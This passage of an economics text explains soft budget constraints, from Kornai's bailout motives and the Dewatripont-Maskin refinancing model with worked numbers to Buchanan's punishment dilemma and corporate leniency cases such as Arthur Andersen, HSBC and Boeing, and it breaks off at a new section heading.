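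A soft budget constraint can arise even when the supporter is not a government or the organisation it supports is not a state firm. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, give the American examples of the bailout of the savings and loan associations, specialised mortgage lenders, and the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. They describe both as government bailouts, but in the second the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's creditors together, and those private firms provided the money.

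### Why supporters pay

Kornai and colleagues list six motives for rescuing a failing organisation. A supporter may already have money in it and hope to get more of that money back by paying again. A government may fear the layoffs and lost votes that would follow a closure. It may also feel responsible for its firms, much as a parent does for a child. This motive, paternalism, was prominent in Kornai's early work.

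Officials may want to protect their reputations, because a closure would show that they had backed or supervised a failure. Guriev (2018), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, uses this motive to explain why governments do not privatise state firms that perform badly. A sale would force the officials in charge to recognise the loss, so they keep the firm going and gamble on a recovery. The fifth motive is fear that one failure will bring down suppliers, lenders or customers. The sixth is corruption, where the organisation's managers secure the rescue with bribes or favours.

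Most of these motives can make L, the enforcer's loss from failure, larger than the cost of a rescue, at least for the official who decides. A closure that cost taxpayers very little could end a minister's career. Fear of a chain of failures is the motive most likely to remain if someone with no personal stake makes the decision.

### Hidden support

Rescues take three forms. Fiscal rescues include subsidies, tax cuts and taxes the state lets go unpaid. Credit rescues include new loans to firms that will probably not repay them, and extensions of old loans. Indirect rescues raise a firm's revenue without a payment from the state or a bank, for example through a tariff on competing imports or a higher official price.

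One kind of support can easily replace another. Suppose a firm loses 100 a year and the state pays it 100. The state then announces a reform and cuts the subsidy to 20. But the tax office lets 25 go unpaid, the state bank lends 35 that will never be repaid, and the price office approves an increase that brings in 20 from customers. The published subsidy has fallen by 80%, but the firm has no more reason to be careful than before. Its manager may even conclude that the state will do almost anything to save it.

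Kornai and Matits measured only taxes and subsidies but suspected that credit and price-setting were also soft. They argued that taxes and subsidies could keep budgets soft even if banks and price authorities were strict. Softness can also spread from one channel to another. Asztalos, Bokros and Surányi (1984) complained in *Reform and Financial Institutional System in Hungary* that the state handed out budget money with weak demands for a return, and that this also loosened bank lending standards.

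### Cases at the edge of the definition

A factory with fire insurance may become less careful because it expects the insurer to cover the cost of a fire. This is moral hazard, but the factory's budget constraint is still hard if the premium reflects the risk, because the factory pays for its cover out of its own revenue. The constraint would become soft if the factory let its policy lapse and counted on the government to rebuild it after a fire.

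A rescue that nobody expected also falls outside the definition. If a careful firm fails through bad luck and the government unexpectedly saves it, the rescue cannot have influenced how the firm behaved beforehand. But it may well influence how the firm and its competitors behave afterwards, so the first rescue in an industry can create a soft budget constraint.

An organisation that receives a permanent subsidy can have a hard or a soft budget constraint. Suppose a city openly pays its theatre 5 million a year and the theatre spends 1 million more than it has. If the city refuses to add anything and the theatre has to cancel productions, its constraint is hard, even though it could never survive on ticket sales. If the city pays the extra million and the theatre had counted on this, the constraint is soft. The difference is whether the payment grows with the deficit, so a large fixed subsidy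 may encourage less waste than a small one that is always open to negotiation.

An unemployed person who lives on welfare may meet every part of the definition of a soft budget constraint except the requirement to be an organisation. Kornai and colleagues leave individuals out by convention, though his incentives may be the same as a firm's. Buchanan's game, the Samaritan's dilemma, already covers his case.

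### Politicians who want the surplus workers

In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), Shleifer and Vishny drop the assumption made so far that the supporter pays reluctantly and would prefer a careful firm. They argue that politicians know many state firms are wasteful and allow it because the waste is useful to them. Surplus jobs at good wages win the support of the people who hold them. Politicians pay for these jobs with subsidies, which Shleifer and Vishny say are often called soft budget constraints.

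In their model, a politician and a manager bargain over L, which here stands for the number of surplus workers and not for the cost of failure, and over T, the net transfer from the treasury. The politician gets a benefit B(L) from the workers and bears a political cost C(T) for the transfer. This cost is usually smaller than the transfer itself because the money isn't his. Leaving bribes aside, his payoff is

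B(L) − C(T),

and the manager's is

απ + T − wL,

where π is the firm's profit before it hires anyone it doesn't need, α is the share of profit that belongs to the manager and private shareholders, and w is the wage.

Suppose a private firm earns 10 and its manager controls hiring. A politician offers a subsidy of 7 if the firm takes on six surplus workers at a wage of 1 each, which leaves the manager with a gain of 1. If the politician values the jobs at 9 and the political damage to him from the subsidy is 4, he gains 5, while taxpayers lose 7. The firm was never in danger of failing, and nobody has broken a promise. Unlike a reluctant rescuer, who may gain by binding himself never to rescue, this politician would lose 5 by binding himself never to subsidise, so he will oppose any such rule, though taxpayers might want one.

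In this account, ownership makes no difference if politicians and managers can bribe each other freely, because they agree on the same number of surplus workers whoever owns or controls the firm. If they cannot, privatisation helps only when control over hiring also passes to the owners. If the politician keeps that control, privatisation makes matters worse, because he can make the owners pay for surplus workers out of profits that would have gone to the treasury in a state firm.

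Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1996), in *A Theory of Privatisation*, explain why privatisation can reduce waste. A politician who wants surplus jobs in a private firm has to subsidise it, and voters object more to the subsidy than to a state firm quietly wasting its profits. They add that privatisation works better alongside a tight monetary policy, and when the new owners are profit-seeking investors rather than the firm's own employees or managers.

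Maskin and Xu reply that the commitment explanation can include politics. A government that cares about jobs as well as profits has even more reason to keep paying for a bad project once it has begun, because layoffs are unpopular. Evidence of political motives, such as more rescues before elections, therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The Hungarian firms' financial accounts cannot either. Firms with larger losses got more help, but Kornai and Matits had no measure of surplus staff, and a firm might have been losing money because officials wanted it to employ too many people.

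A better test is how the payer reacts when a firm gets rid of workers it does not need. A reluctant rescuer should be pleased, because the firm is now less likely to ask for money, whereas a politician who is buying jobs should object and may withdraw the subsidy. Shleifer and Vishny mention a case from French-speaking Africa, where governments gave some managers of state firms contracts that rewarded efficiency. When the managers began to lay people off, politicians often cancelled the contracts and ordered them to return to the old policies. That is hard to explain if the politicians' only problem was that they could not refuse rescues. It is less decisive against Maskin and Xu's version, since a government that values employment might dislike the layoffs too. It would help to know whether the same politicians would have accepted a binding ban on subsidies before any firm was in trouble,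 because a government that regrets its rescues has a reason to accept one and a politician who is buying jobs does not.

### Samaritans and supporting organisations

Buchanan's Samaritan is one person who gives away her own money, typically out of sympathy, whereas Kornai's supporter is an organisation that often spends other people's money and may have no sympathy for the firm it saves. For example, a bank that lends again to recover an old loan acts in its own interest. Of the six motives, paternalism is the closest to the Samaritan's.

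The incentives can still be the same. If a firm runs a deficit only when it is careless, its supporter has the same preferences as the passive Samaritan. The supporter would rather not pay, but will pay to prevent a closure. A firm that can run up the deficit first therefore gets the outcome it prefers. In both cases the rescuer wishes the recipient had behaved differently but helps anyway, and the recipient knows this when deciding what to do. Shleifer and Vishny's politician does not fit this pattern, because he wants the firm to employ surplus workers.

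The number of recipients also matters. Buchanan's Samaritan can try strategic courage on one person and see whether he starts to work. If a ministry with 1,600 firms lets one of them fail, the others may become more careful, which gives it a reason for courage that the Samaritan lacks. But they will also remember the firms it has saved, and in Hungary it saved nearly all of them.

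## Why a lender pays again for a project it regrets

A lender that cares only about money can find that paying again is its best choice, even though it wishes it had never funded the project. A ministry that rescues nearly every failing firm is therefore not necessarily sentimental or corrupt. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, economists worked out how this happens.

### A manager who can count on the centre

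Mark Schaffer's *The Credible-Commitment Problem in the Center-Enterprise Relationship* (1989) describes a game between the manager of a state firm and the planning authority above him (the centre). The manager chooses whether to work hard. If he doesn't, the firm cannot deliver its output unless the centre puts in more money. The centre wants the output, so it pays, and a manager who expects this has no reason to work hard.

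Suppose the centre gives the firm a budget of 6 for output worth 10. If the manager works, the centre gains 4. If he shirks, the firm runs out of money and needs another 5. The centre then pays, because it would get output worth 10 for the extra 5 and nothing if it refused, even though its total spending of 11 exceeds the value of the output.

The centre can foresee this as easily as the manager can and would do better not to fund the firm, so the game does not explain why the centre takes part. It also does not explain why capitalist firms are rescued less often than socialist ones, since a private bank could face the same choice between 5 and nothing. Maskin and Xu note that the early models, including Schaffer's, left this difference unexplained.

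### Good projects and poor ones

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) offer an answer to both questions in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. In their model, the lender takes part because it cannot tell good projects from poor ones at the start, and the good ones are worth funding. They argue that capitalist firms get fewer rescues because credit in a market economy comes from many lenders, which can make a second payment less attractive.

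Kornai, Maskin and Roland set out a compact version of the model in their 2003 article. Each manager knows whether his project is good or poor, but the lender knows only what share of all projects are good. If a manager submits his project, the lender can pay 1 to start it. A good project then finishes and pays off. A poor one has produced nothing by this point, and the lender now knows it is poor. The lender can liquidate the project, by stopping it and selling what is left, or refinance it, by paying another 1 to finish it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's original version, a poor project is a slow one that needs two periods instead of one.

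Let R be the money that a finished poor project brings in, B the manager's personal benefit from it, such as perks or a better reputation, and X its effect on everyone else. Let R₀, B₀ and X₀ be the same three things for a project that the lender liquidates. B is positive and B₀ is negative, because a manager whose project is stopped has wasted his effort. A lender that counts all these effects will pay the second 1 if

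R + B + X − 1 > R₀ + B₀ + X₀.

The project should never have started if, once finished, it is worth less than the two outlays together:

R + B + X < 2.

A project that meets both conditions has a soft budget constraint. The lender would refuse to fund the project if it knew the truth at the start, but will pay to finish it once it has begun.

The manager's decision depends on how likely he thinks refinancing is. Call that probability s, the degree of softness. He gains from submitting a poor project if

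sB + (1 − s)B₀ > 0, or s > −B₀ / (B − B₀).

The lender's decision to fund anything depends on the share of good projects, α. Let G be what a good project is worth after deducting its single outlay. If managers submit everything and the lender refinances every poor project, lending is worthwhile when

αG > (1 − α)(2 − R − B − X).

### The model in numbers

Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.1 in money and is worth 0.5 to its manager. Liquidation returns 0.5 in money and leaves the manager 0.3 worse off. A good project is worth 1.8 in total, and no project affects anyone else.

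| Outcome | Total return | Outlays | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project, finished | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Poor project, refinanced | 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Poor project, liquidated | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |

By the time the lender discovers that a project is poor, it has already spent its initial investment of 1. Investing another 1 returns 1.6, a gain of 0.6, whereas liquidation yields 0.2. The lender therefore pays again, although the project loses 0.4 overall.

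A manager with a poor project gains 0.5 if the lender refinances it and loses 0.3 if the lender doesn't, so he applies when the chance of refinancing is above 0.375. Since this lender always prefers to refinance, the chance is 1 and every manager with a poor project applies.

Each good project adds 0.8 and each poor one takes away 0.4, so funding every project adds value overall if more than a third are good. If half are good, the average value per project in the pool is 0.2. If the lender could commit to liquidating poor projects, their managers would not seek funding, and the average across the same pool would double to 0.4 because only the good half would be funded.

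The damage can also occur without a rescue. If only 30% of projects were good, funding every project would lose an average of 0.04 per project, so a lender that couldn't commit to refusing more money would fund none. The good projects, worth an average of 0.24 across all projects, good and poor, would go unbuilt because the lender couldn't keep the poor ones out.

A lender that tries to be tougher may do worse until it is tough enough to deter poor projects. If half the projects are good, the average value is 0.2 times s, the chance of refinancing, while managers keep submitting poor projects. Cutting that chance from 100% to 50% halves the average from 0.2 to 0.1, because the lender abandons projects worth finishing and deters nobody. Managers stop submitting poor projects only when the chance falls below 37.5%, and the average then jumps to 0.4.

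The jump is sharp because every manager in the example has the same amount at stake. If some had more to lose from liquidation than others, the managers would drop out one group at a time. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which uses Dewatripont and Maskin's account of why the centre won't cancel projects, assumes this kind of gradual response, in which a producer's effort falls as rescue becomes more likely.

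### Why the first outlay matters

The two conditions leave a range of values in which a poor project is worth finishing but was not worth starting. With liquidation worth 0.2, the range runs from 1.2 to 2, and the example's 1.6 lies in the middle. The range is 0.8 wide, which is the part of the first outlay that the lender cannot get back. If liquidation returned the whole 1, the range would disappear, because any project worth continuing would also have been worth starting.

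The problem should therefore be worst where the money goes into things that have no other use. A developer can take over a half-built office block and finish it, but a half-dug tunnel is worth almost nothing to anyone else. A manager may even have a reason to choose the tunnel, since a lender that can recover little by stopping is more likely to keep paying.

The lender ignores the first outlay, as textbooks recommend, and compares only what it can still gain or lose, so it isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy of continuing with a bad project because of what it has already spent. A lender that insisted on each project covering its whole cost would refuse the second payment, since 1.6 is less than 2. It would lose 0.4 each time it refused, but managers who knew its rule would not bring it poor projects.

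The same reasoning can lead to repeated rescues. Suppose each further outlay of 1 has an 80% chance of finishing a poor project and otherwise leaves it where it was. Finishing takes 1.25 further outlays on average, so carrying on is worth 1.6 − 1.25 = 0.35, which is still more than the 0.2 from liquidation. One poor project in five will need a third outlay, and one in 25 will need a fourth. The lender faces the same choice after each failure and pays again, so it can spend 4 on a project worth 1.6 without ever having misjudged the odds.

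If each outlay had less than about a 71% chance of finishing the project, the lender would liquidate as soon as it found out that the project was poor. A lender that knows the odds therefore does not keep paying for a hopeless project. When a government does, the reason must be effects on other people, politics, or repeated over-optimism about the next payment.

### Whether the lender has to care about the manager

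The lender in the example gives the manager's gains the same weight as money. This assumption, which may look like paternalism, affects whether the lender refinances. A lender interested only in money would compare 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 from refinancing with 0.5 from liquidation, and would liquidate. The manager would then lose 0.8 and would gladly pay to prevent it, but he has no capital of his own.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's original version, the lender is a bank that maximises its profit and has no concern for the manager, and an abandoned project returns nothing. If we change the liquidation value in the example from 0.5 to zero, the bank gains 0.1 by paying again and nothing by stopping, so it pays. It still loses 0.9 on the project overall, but it would otherwise have lost 1. The bank can also raise a poor project's expected return by supervising it, and the 1.1 is that return minus the cost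 of supervision.

Dewatripont and Maskin show that a central lender that maximises the welfare of everyone involved refinances even more readily than a bank does, because it also counts what the manager gains.

Who has the right to decide can matter as much as what the lender wants. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, describes a model by David Li in which refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the manager is in favour. Li used it to represent socialist ownership, where managers had a say over capital that they didn't own. Under the original figures, with a liquidation value of 0.5 and a bank that cares only about money, the bank would gain 0.4 by liquidating. But it would have to pay the manager at least 0.8 to get his consent, so it refinances. The comparison between 0.6 and 0.2 now determines the outcome, even though the bank gives no weight to the manager's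 welfare.

These variations explain why Dewatripont and Maskin call softness the "normal" state of affairs. A lender that has sunk money into a project needs no special motive to continue, and it is harder to explain how some lenders manage to refuse.

### If the lender knows what it is funding

The assumption that quality is hidden explains only the first payment, because the lender knows the project is poor when it makes the second. The lender would still pay again if the project had started for another reason, for example if it was good at first and bad luck made it poor. In that case, though, a manager who could not have foreseen the bad luck did nothing that a threat could have deterred.

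Dewatripont and Maskin also consider a version in which all projects start out alike and the manager's unseen effort determines how quickly he finishes, much as in Schaffer's game. The lender could offer him a reward for finishing early, but it might cost so much that lending would no longer be attractive. A believable threat to stop the project would give him the same incentive at no cost to the lender.

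A lender that can't observe quality could pay managers to reveal it. After signing the contract but before spending anything, it could offer slightly more than 0.5 to any manager who hands the money back. A manager with a poor project would accept, since finishing it is worth only 0.5 to him, and one whose good project was worth more than that to him personally would refuse. A lender that cares only about money would then lose about 0.5 instead of 0.9. Dewatripont and Maskin ruled this out by adding a few "dreadful" projects, which the lender usually detects before it spends anything. Offering managers money to withdraw would undermine that check. The objection is plausible, since a lender known to make such offers will attract applicants who only want the payment.

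A more recent theory does not depend on hidden information. Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sánchez (2023), in *Evergreening*, study a bank that knows exactly how weak a firm is but has already lent it money. "Evergreening" means lending more to a firm close to default to keep it alive. Suppose the firm owes the bank 100 and will close unless it gets a new loan on terms so generous that they cost the bank 30. The bank gives up the 30 to save the 100. A lender with no old loan to protect would offer only its usual terms, and the firm would close. Weaker firms can therefore get better terms than stronger ones.

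FRBSF Economic Letter's *Do Banks Lend to Distressed Firms?* (2023), a summary of the same research, explains that the bank stops supporting a firm once doing so would cost more than the old loan is worth.

Faria-e-Castro and his co-authors looked for this behaviour in loan records that large American banks supply to the Federal Reserve. They compared how different banks treated the same firm. When a firm was in distress, banks that held a larger share of its debt lent it relatively more, and at lower interest rates. The records cover 2014 to 2019, when the economy was growing and the banks had plenty of capital, so the finding doesn't depend on a crisis or on banks hiding losses that might make them insolvent. The comparison assumes that a firm wants the same amount of credit from each of its banks. The finding supports the claim that old loans lead to new ones, but the study doesn't test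 whether firms had been less careful because they expected further lending.

Berglof and Roland (1998) compared several models of bank lending in countries moving from central planning to markets. They found that in all of them, refinancing is the better choice once the project has begun, so the threat to liquidate is not credible. The models differ mainly in how the lender gets into that position.

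A government can also end up paying when there is no unfinished project. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist deliberately passes up an investment that would cut its costs. Suppose the investment would give it a profit of 10, and that without it the firm loses 5 by producing. Society still gains 40 if the firm produces, so the government would pay up to that much to keep it going. If the firm can bargain for half, it receives 20 and ends up with 15, which is better than 10. The government pays because nobody else makes the product, even though it has sunk nothing into the firm and knows everything about it. The model also gives another reason for the government to take part, since production is worth having even after the subsidy.

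### If there is more than one lender

A single lender can easily make the second payment because it already has a stake in the project and has the money. Dewatripont and Maskin stress the money, and by a large bank they really mean a liquid one, with funds still available to lend. A bank that has only one unit of capital to lend cannot refinance a project by itself, while a central authority that can print money always can.

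Real cases rarely fit either extreme. All the firms in the American comparison had more than one bank, and the banks with more at stake still treated them more gently. The incentive seems to grow with the lender's share of the debt, so it doesn't require a single lender.

### If the lender cares about its reputation

The weakest assumption seems to be that the lender cannot earn a reputation for refusing. Suppose it has just funded 100 projects, half of them poor, and liquidates the 50 poor ones, giving up 0.4 on each, or 20 in total. If managers now believe that it will always do this, the next 100 projects in the pool will yield 40 instead of 20. The lender then recovers its loss in one round, sooner than Buchanan's Samaritan, who had only one recipient, and gains another 20 in every later round.

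On these figures, a patient lender with many projects should be tough, and a ministry with 1,600 firms even tougher. Maskin acknowledged that the failure of reputation in these models was "simply assumed, rather than explained."

Several explanations are possible. The argument behind Selten's chain-store paradox applies if everyone knows when the lending will end. Managers may think a wave of closures reflects a temporary shortage of money and wait for it to end. The minister blamed for 50 closures may have left office before the better projects arrive. And 50 closures at once could do more harm than 50 spread over several years, in which case the loss would exceed 20.

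Some of these explanations rely on political motives. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a lender can have reason to rescue a single project without being paternalistic or corrupt. But a government with hundreds of firms would soon save more by refusing rescues than it lost. To explain why it keeps rescuing them for decades, we may need to assume that officials have short careers or strongly dislike closures.

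A lender could also try to deter managers in other ways, such as having those who submit poor projects sent to prison. Dewatripont and Maskin doubt that this would help, because a lender that needs the manager to finish the project will not want him in jail.

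## Refusing a rescue and imposing a punishment

A lender that needs a manager to finish his project would hurt itself by cutting off his money or by sending him to prison, so it has the same reason to avoid both. *Corporate prosecutions in the United States* (2021) draws a similar parallel about the 2008 financial crisis, after which large banks escaped both bankruptcy and criminal prosecution. Critics called them "too big to fail" and "too big to jail". Both threats depend on the same inequality, but the enforcer has to do different things to carry them out.

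### One inequality, two kinds of threat

Let K be what the enforcer would lose by carrying out a threat when the time comes, and M what it would lose by giving way. The threat is credible if

K < M.

When the threat is to refuse a rescue, K is the cost of failure, L, and M is the cost of the rescue. In the first numerical example, K was 100 and M was 30. When the threat is a punishment, K includes the cost of investigation and prison places, plus any harm to bystanders that the enforcer cares about, minus any fine the enforcer collects. M is what the enforcer loses by letting the offender go, such as public trust. K also includes L if the penalty would close the entity.

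M is usually larger for a rescue, because a bailout costs money and that gives the enforcer some reason to refuse. Leniency usually costs nothing at the time and may even save money, so unless the public is angry, even a small K can make a punishment an empty threat.

| | Refusing a rescue | Imposing a punishment |
|---|---|---|
| What the enforcer must do | Withhold help | Investigate, prove the case and impose the penalty |
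| What happens if it does nothing | The entity fails | The entity escapes |
| Who bears the cost | Owners, workers, customers and lenders | The offender, and others if the penalty weakens the entity |
| Whether guilt matters | No, bad luck is enough | Yes |

A commitment to refuse a rescue can work by taking away the power to act, but a commitment to punish has to make somebody act. A lender can make its refusal believable by having no money left, like Dewatripont and Maskin's small bank, whereas a prosecutor with no money cannot punish anybody. Disagreement also prevents action, so a failing bank closes if ministers cannot agree what to do about it, but a bank that might be charged stays open if prosecutors cannot agree whether to charge it.

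A punishment can be limited to entities that were careless, sparing those that failed through bad luck. In the first numerical example, an enforcer that bound itself to refuse every rescue lost 10 on average, because one careful entity in ten still failed. If the enforcer instead rescues every entity that fails and then fines the careless ones 5, carelessness costs an entity 2.5 on average and care costs 2, so the entity takes care. The enforcer then pays for a rescue one time in ten and loses only 3 on average. But it has to prove carelessness, and if it could do so only half the time, the fine would have to exceed 8. The entity must also be able to pay the fine without failing again, or the enforcer would suffer the loss of 100 that the rescue had prevented.

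### Buchanan's punishment dilemma

"The Punishment Dilemma", chapter 8 of Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty*, treats the unwillingness to punish as a general problem of law and links it in a footnote to his essay on the Samaritan's dilemma. People want others to obey the law, so somebody has to punish those who don't. But most people, he thought, dislike inflicting pain even on the guilty. They also know that they may break laws themselves, such as traffic rules, and that courts sometimes convict the innocent.

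Timing adds to the reluctance to punish. People choose a penalty to prevent crimes, but officials impose it only after it has failed to prevent one, when it can no longer undo the damage. In Buchanan's example, B has already committed a crime, and A, who is not the victim, has a say in whether the community punishes him. Punishing B would give A a payoff of −2 and B −10. Letting B go would give B +4 and A only −1, because A dislikes seeing him escape, so A lets him go.

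Before any crime, A chooses whether to commit to punishing B. If B obeys the law, A gets 4 and B gets 2. Buchanan supposed that B would certainly steal if he expected no punishment, and that a firm commitment to six months in jail would stop him two times out of three.

| A's policy | Chance that B obeys | A's result if B obeys | A's result if B steals | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | 2/3 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
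| Do not punish | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

A should therefore commit to punishing, though he will regret it one time in three. On these figures, committing is worthwhile if it prevents more than one theft in six. Buchanan added a second group of people, for whom the same punishment would prevent only one theft in ten. A would average −1.4 by punishing them, so he would do better not to.

A harsher sentence, which gives A a payoff of −5 each time it is imposed instead of −2, would deter three quarters of the first group and half of the second. A would then average 1.75 with the first group, worse than under the milder sentence, and −0.5 with the second, better than without punishment. The best penalty differs between the groups, but Buchanan thought a community would have to apply one rule to everybody. If the groups are equally large, the harsher sentence gives A the better overall average, 0.625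 against 0.3.

Buchanan also thought the problem could worsen by itself. People who care less about the future commit more crimes, because punishment comes later, and they punish less, because the benefits of punishing also come later. Lighter punishment then encourages more crime. In the book's preface, Buchanan warned that law-abiding people's unwillingness to punish would eventually destroy social order. His argument depends on his claim that observers suffer when they see offenders punished. He conceded that some people enjoy seeing it, especially after serious crimes, which would reduce the problem.

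Buchanan's remedy was to choose penalties before anyone breaks the law, as part of a society's basic rules, and to give an outside agent instructions that nobody can revoke. He imagined a television set that explodes when a thief moves it. It would deter any thief who knew about it, but he expected people would not tolerate such devices and a court would probably make the owner compensate the thief. He was hardly more hopeful about human enforcers, because citizens disagree about how severe penalties should be, few of them have reason to study the question, and democracies tend to abandon their rules after seeing them in operation. An agent independent enough to ignore the public might be impossible to control, a problem Buchanan left for his next chapter.

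### How patient an enforcer has to be

Later economists built this difficulty into formal models of crime. Emons (2002), in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, pointed out that the standard models rely on threats the government would not carry out. If collecting a fine costs anything and the government does not value the money, it will not collect the fine once the crime has happened. Emons restores the incentive by letting the government benefit from fines. Boadway, Marceau and Marchand (1994), in *Time-Consistent Criminal Sanctions*, similarly found that in a single period, an enforcer that cannot commit itself imposes a minimal penalty and deters nobody. They then let crimes recur, so that the enforcer can build a reputation.

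Baker and Miceli (2003), in *Credible Criminal Enforcement*, calculate how patient such an enforcer must be. They assume that fines cost nothing to impose, so the temptation is to save on policing. Once the announced policy has deterred whoever it is going to deter, the enforcer could save money by catching nobody, but offenders would never believe it again. Let H be social welfare under the announced policy before the cost of policing, H₀ the same without any deterrence, c the cost of policing and δ the weight the enforcer gives to the next period relative to this one. The policy is credible if

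δ(H − H₀) ≥ c.

With prison sentences, the right-hand side also includes the cost of imprisonment. In one example, δ must be at least b/(2b + f²), where b is the most anyone can gain from a crime and f is the largest possible fine. If both are 1, the enforcer must value the next period at least a third as much as this one. Doubling the maximum fine lowers the minimum to a sixth, because the enforcer can then rely less on policing.

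A police force that deals with thousands of thefts should easily meet this condition. It is harder to meet with a few very large companies, since the next comparable case may be years away and someone else may then be in office. Fining them may also do harm. American sentencing guidelines, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Trade Commission all allow for smaller penalties when a full one would threaten a company's survival. In *Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct*, Atkinson (2024) models a company that foresees this leniency. It borrows more so that a fine would be more likely to ruin it, then misbehaves, knowing that prosecutors will hold back. Atkinson acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence on how many jobs fines eliminate.

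### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

Werle (2019), in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, describes a bank that could earn $500 million from an illegal business, with a 10% chance that the government finds out. A fine of $5 billion would cancel the expected gain. But the managers know that regulators think a fine of $2 billion or more would endanger the financial system. If the largest fine they face is therefore $2 billion, the expected fine is $200 million and the crime earns $300 million on average. To deter the bank with that fine, the government would have to catch it at least a quarter of the time.

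Prosecutors had learned from the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen how destructive a charge can be. In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. Baker (2019), in *Prosecuting in the Shadows*, puts the loss at some 85,000 jobs, roughly the firm's entire worldwide staff, but many of them moved to rival firms.

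The department carried out its threat, but the outcome made later threats less believable. Baker cites the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who argued in *Too Big to Jail* (2014) that criticism of the case helped push prosecutors towards two gentler arrangements. They could file a charge and drop it later if the company kept to certain terms (a deferred prosecution agreement), or promise not to prosecute on the same condition (a non-prosecution agreement). Prosecutors had barely used either before 2001.

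In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder hundreds of millions of dollars and that it had broken American sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion and accepted an outside monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement. Officials said a criminal charge could have led the bank to lose its American licence and destabilised the financial system. In March 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. Two months later he told a House committee that no bank was too big to jail. His earlier statement is more credible, because an enforcer has good reason not to admit that its threats are weak.

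Garrett found that large public companies receive most of these agreements, whereas most of the companies that courts convict are small. Garrett counted 306 negotiated settlements with companies from 2001 to 2014, and prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of them, 414 people in all (cited in Werle). Companies such as BP, Pfizer, HSBC and JPMorgan offended repeatedly, Garrett also found, and prosecutors rarely treated a new crime as a breach of an existing agreement. But a company with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to break the law than a small one, so its reoffending is weaker evidence than it looks. Unequal treatment is also a legal problem, which Foster (2015) discusses in *Too Big to Prosecute* as a threat to the rule of law.

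### Weak evidence and lobbying

Prosecutors may also settle because they are unsure of winning. This is plausible for cases against individuals, where they have to show what a particular manager knew. Werle argues that prosecutors rely too much on companies' internal investigations, which produce enough evidence for a settlement but often not enough to charge managers. The explanation is less plausible for cases against companies, because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work. Companies that sign deferred prosecution agreements also usually admit the facts.

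Lobbying could explain leniency of every kind, whereas fear of wider harm should make prosecutors reluctant to impose a penalty only if it might cause such harm. HSBC's large payment therefore fits the fear of harm better. But the two explanations overlap, because a warning about wider harm can be both lobbying and correct. Before the settlement, for example, Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had written to the chairman of the Federal Reserve about the risk to financial stability.

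Other critics think prosecutors have too much power over companies. The Heritage Foundation's *The Dangerous Incentive Structures of Nonprosecution and Deferred Prosecution Agreements* argues that the side effects of merely charging a company fit no credible theory of optimal punishment. If a charge alone can ruin a company, it may sign almost anything to avoid one, even if prosecutors would probably not carry out the threat. A company worth $100 billion that sees a 2% chance of ruin would pay up to $2 billion to remove the risk, so a large settlement does not show that the company expected prosecutors to charge it.

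### Boeing

Boeing's case is useful because a judge examined the government's reasons for leniency. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. The department signed a deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing at the same time.

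*United States v. The Boeing Company*, the Justice Department's official record of the case, describes what followed. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the department signed a $1.1 billion non-prosecution agreement that lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

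According to Fortune (2025), the department said that Boeing had improved its quality control and anti-fraud programmes, and that a jury might not convict. O'Connor called the doubt about a conviction "unserious" in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession that covered every element of the charge. The department pointed out that a jury had acquitted a Boeing technical pilot, but O'Connor replied that the pilot's defence was that he was the company's scapegoat. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, since the law did not let him refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

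The crash victims' families appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. It ruled on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused a rehearing in May and issued its mandate on 18 June.

Weak evidence and fear of closing the company are therefore both poor explanations for Boeing's treatment. Prosecutors were ready to accept a guilty plea in July 2024, so they apparently thought Boeing could survive a conviction. O'Connor mentions no harm to workers or airlines in describing their later reasons. The administration that took office in January 2025 may have had different priorities, which would make this a change of mind rather than time inconsistency.

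The case also shows that a court can do little to hold prosecutors to a threat. O'Connor could reject a guilty plea on terms he thought too weak, but he could not stop prosecutors from replacing it with an even weaker agreement. Werle had proposed banning non-prosecution agreements with companies and letting judges review deferred prosecution agreements. Those changes might have prevented this.

### Penalties that leave the firm open

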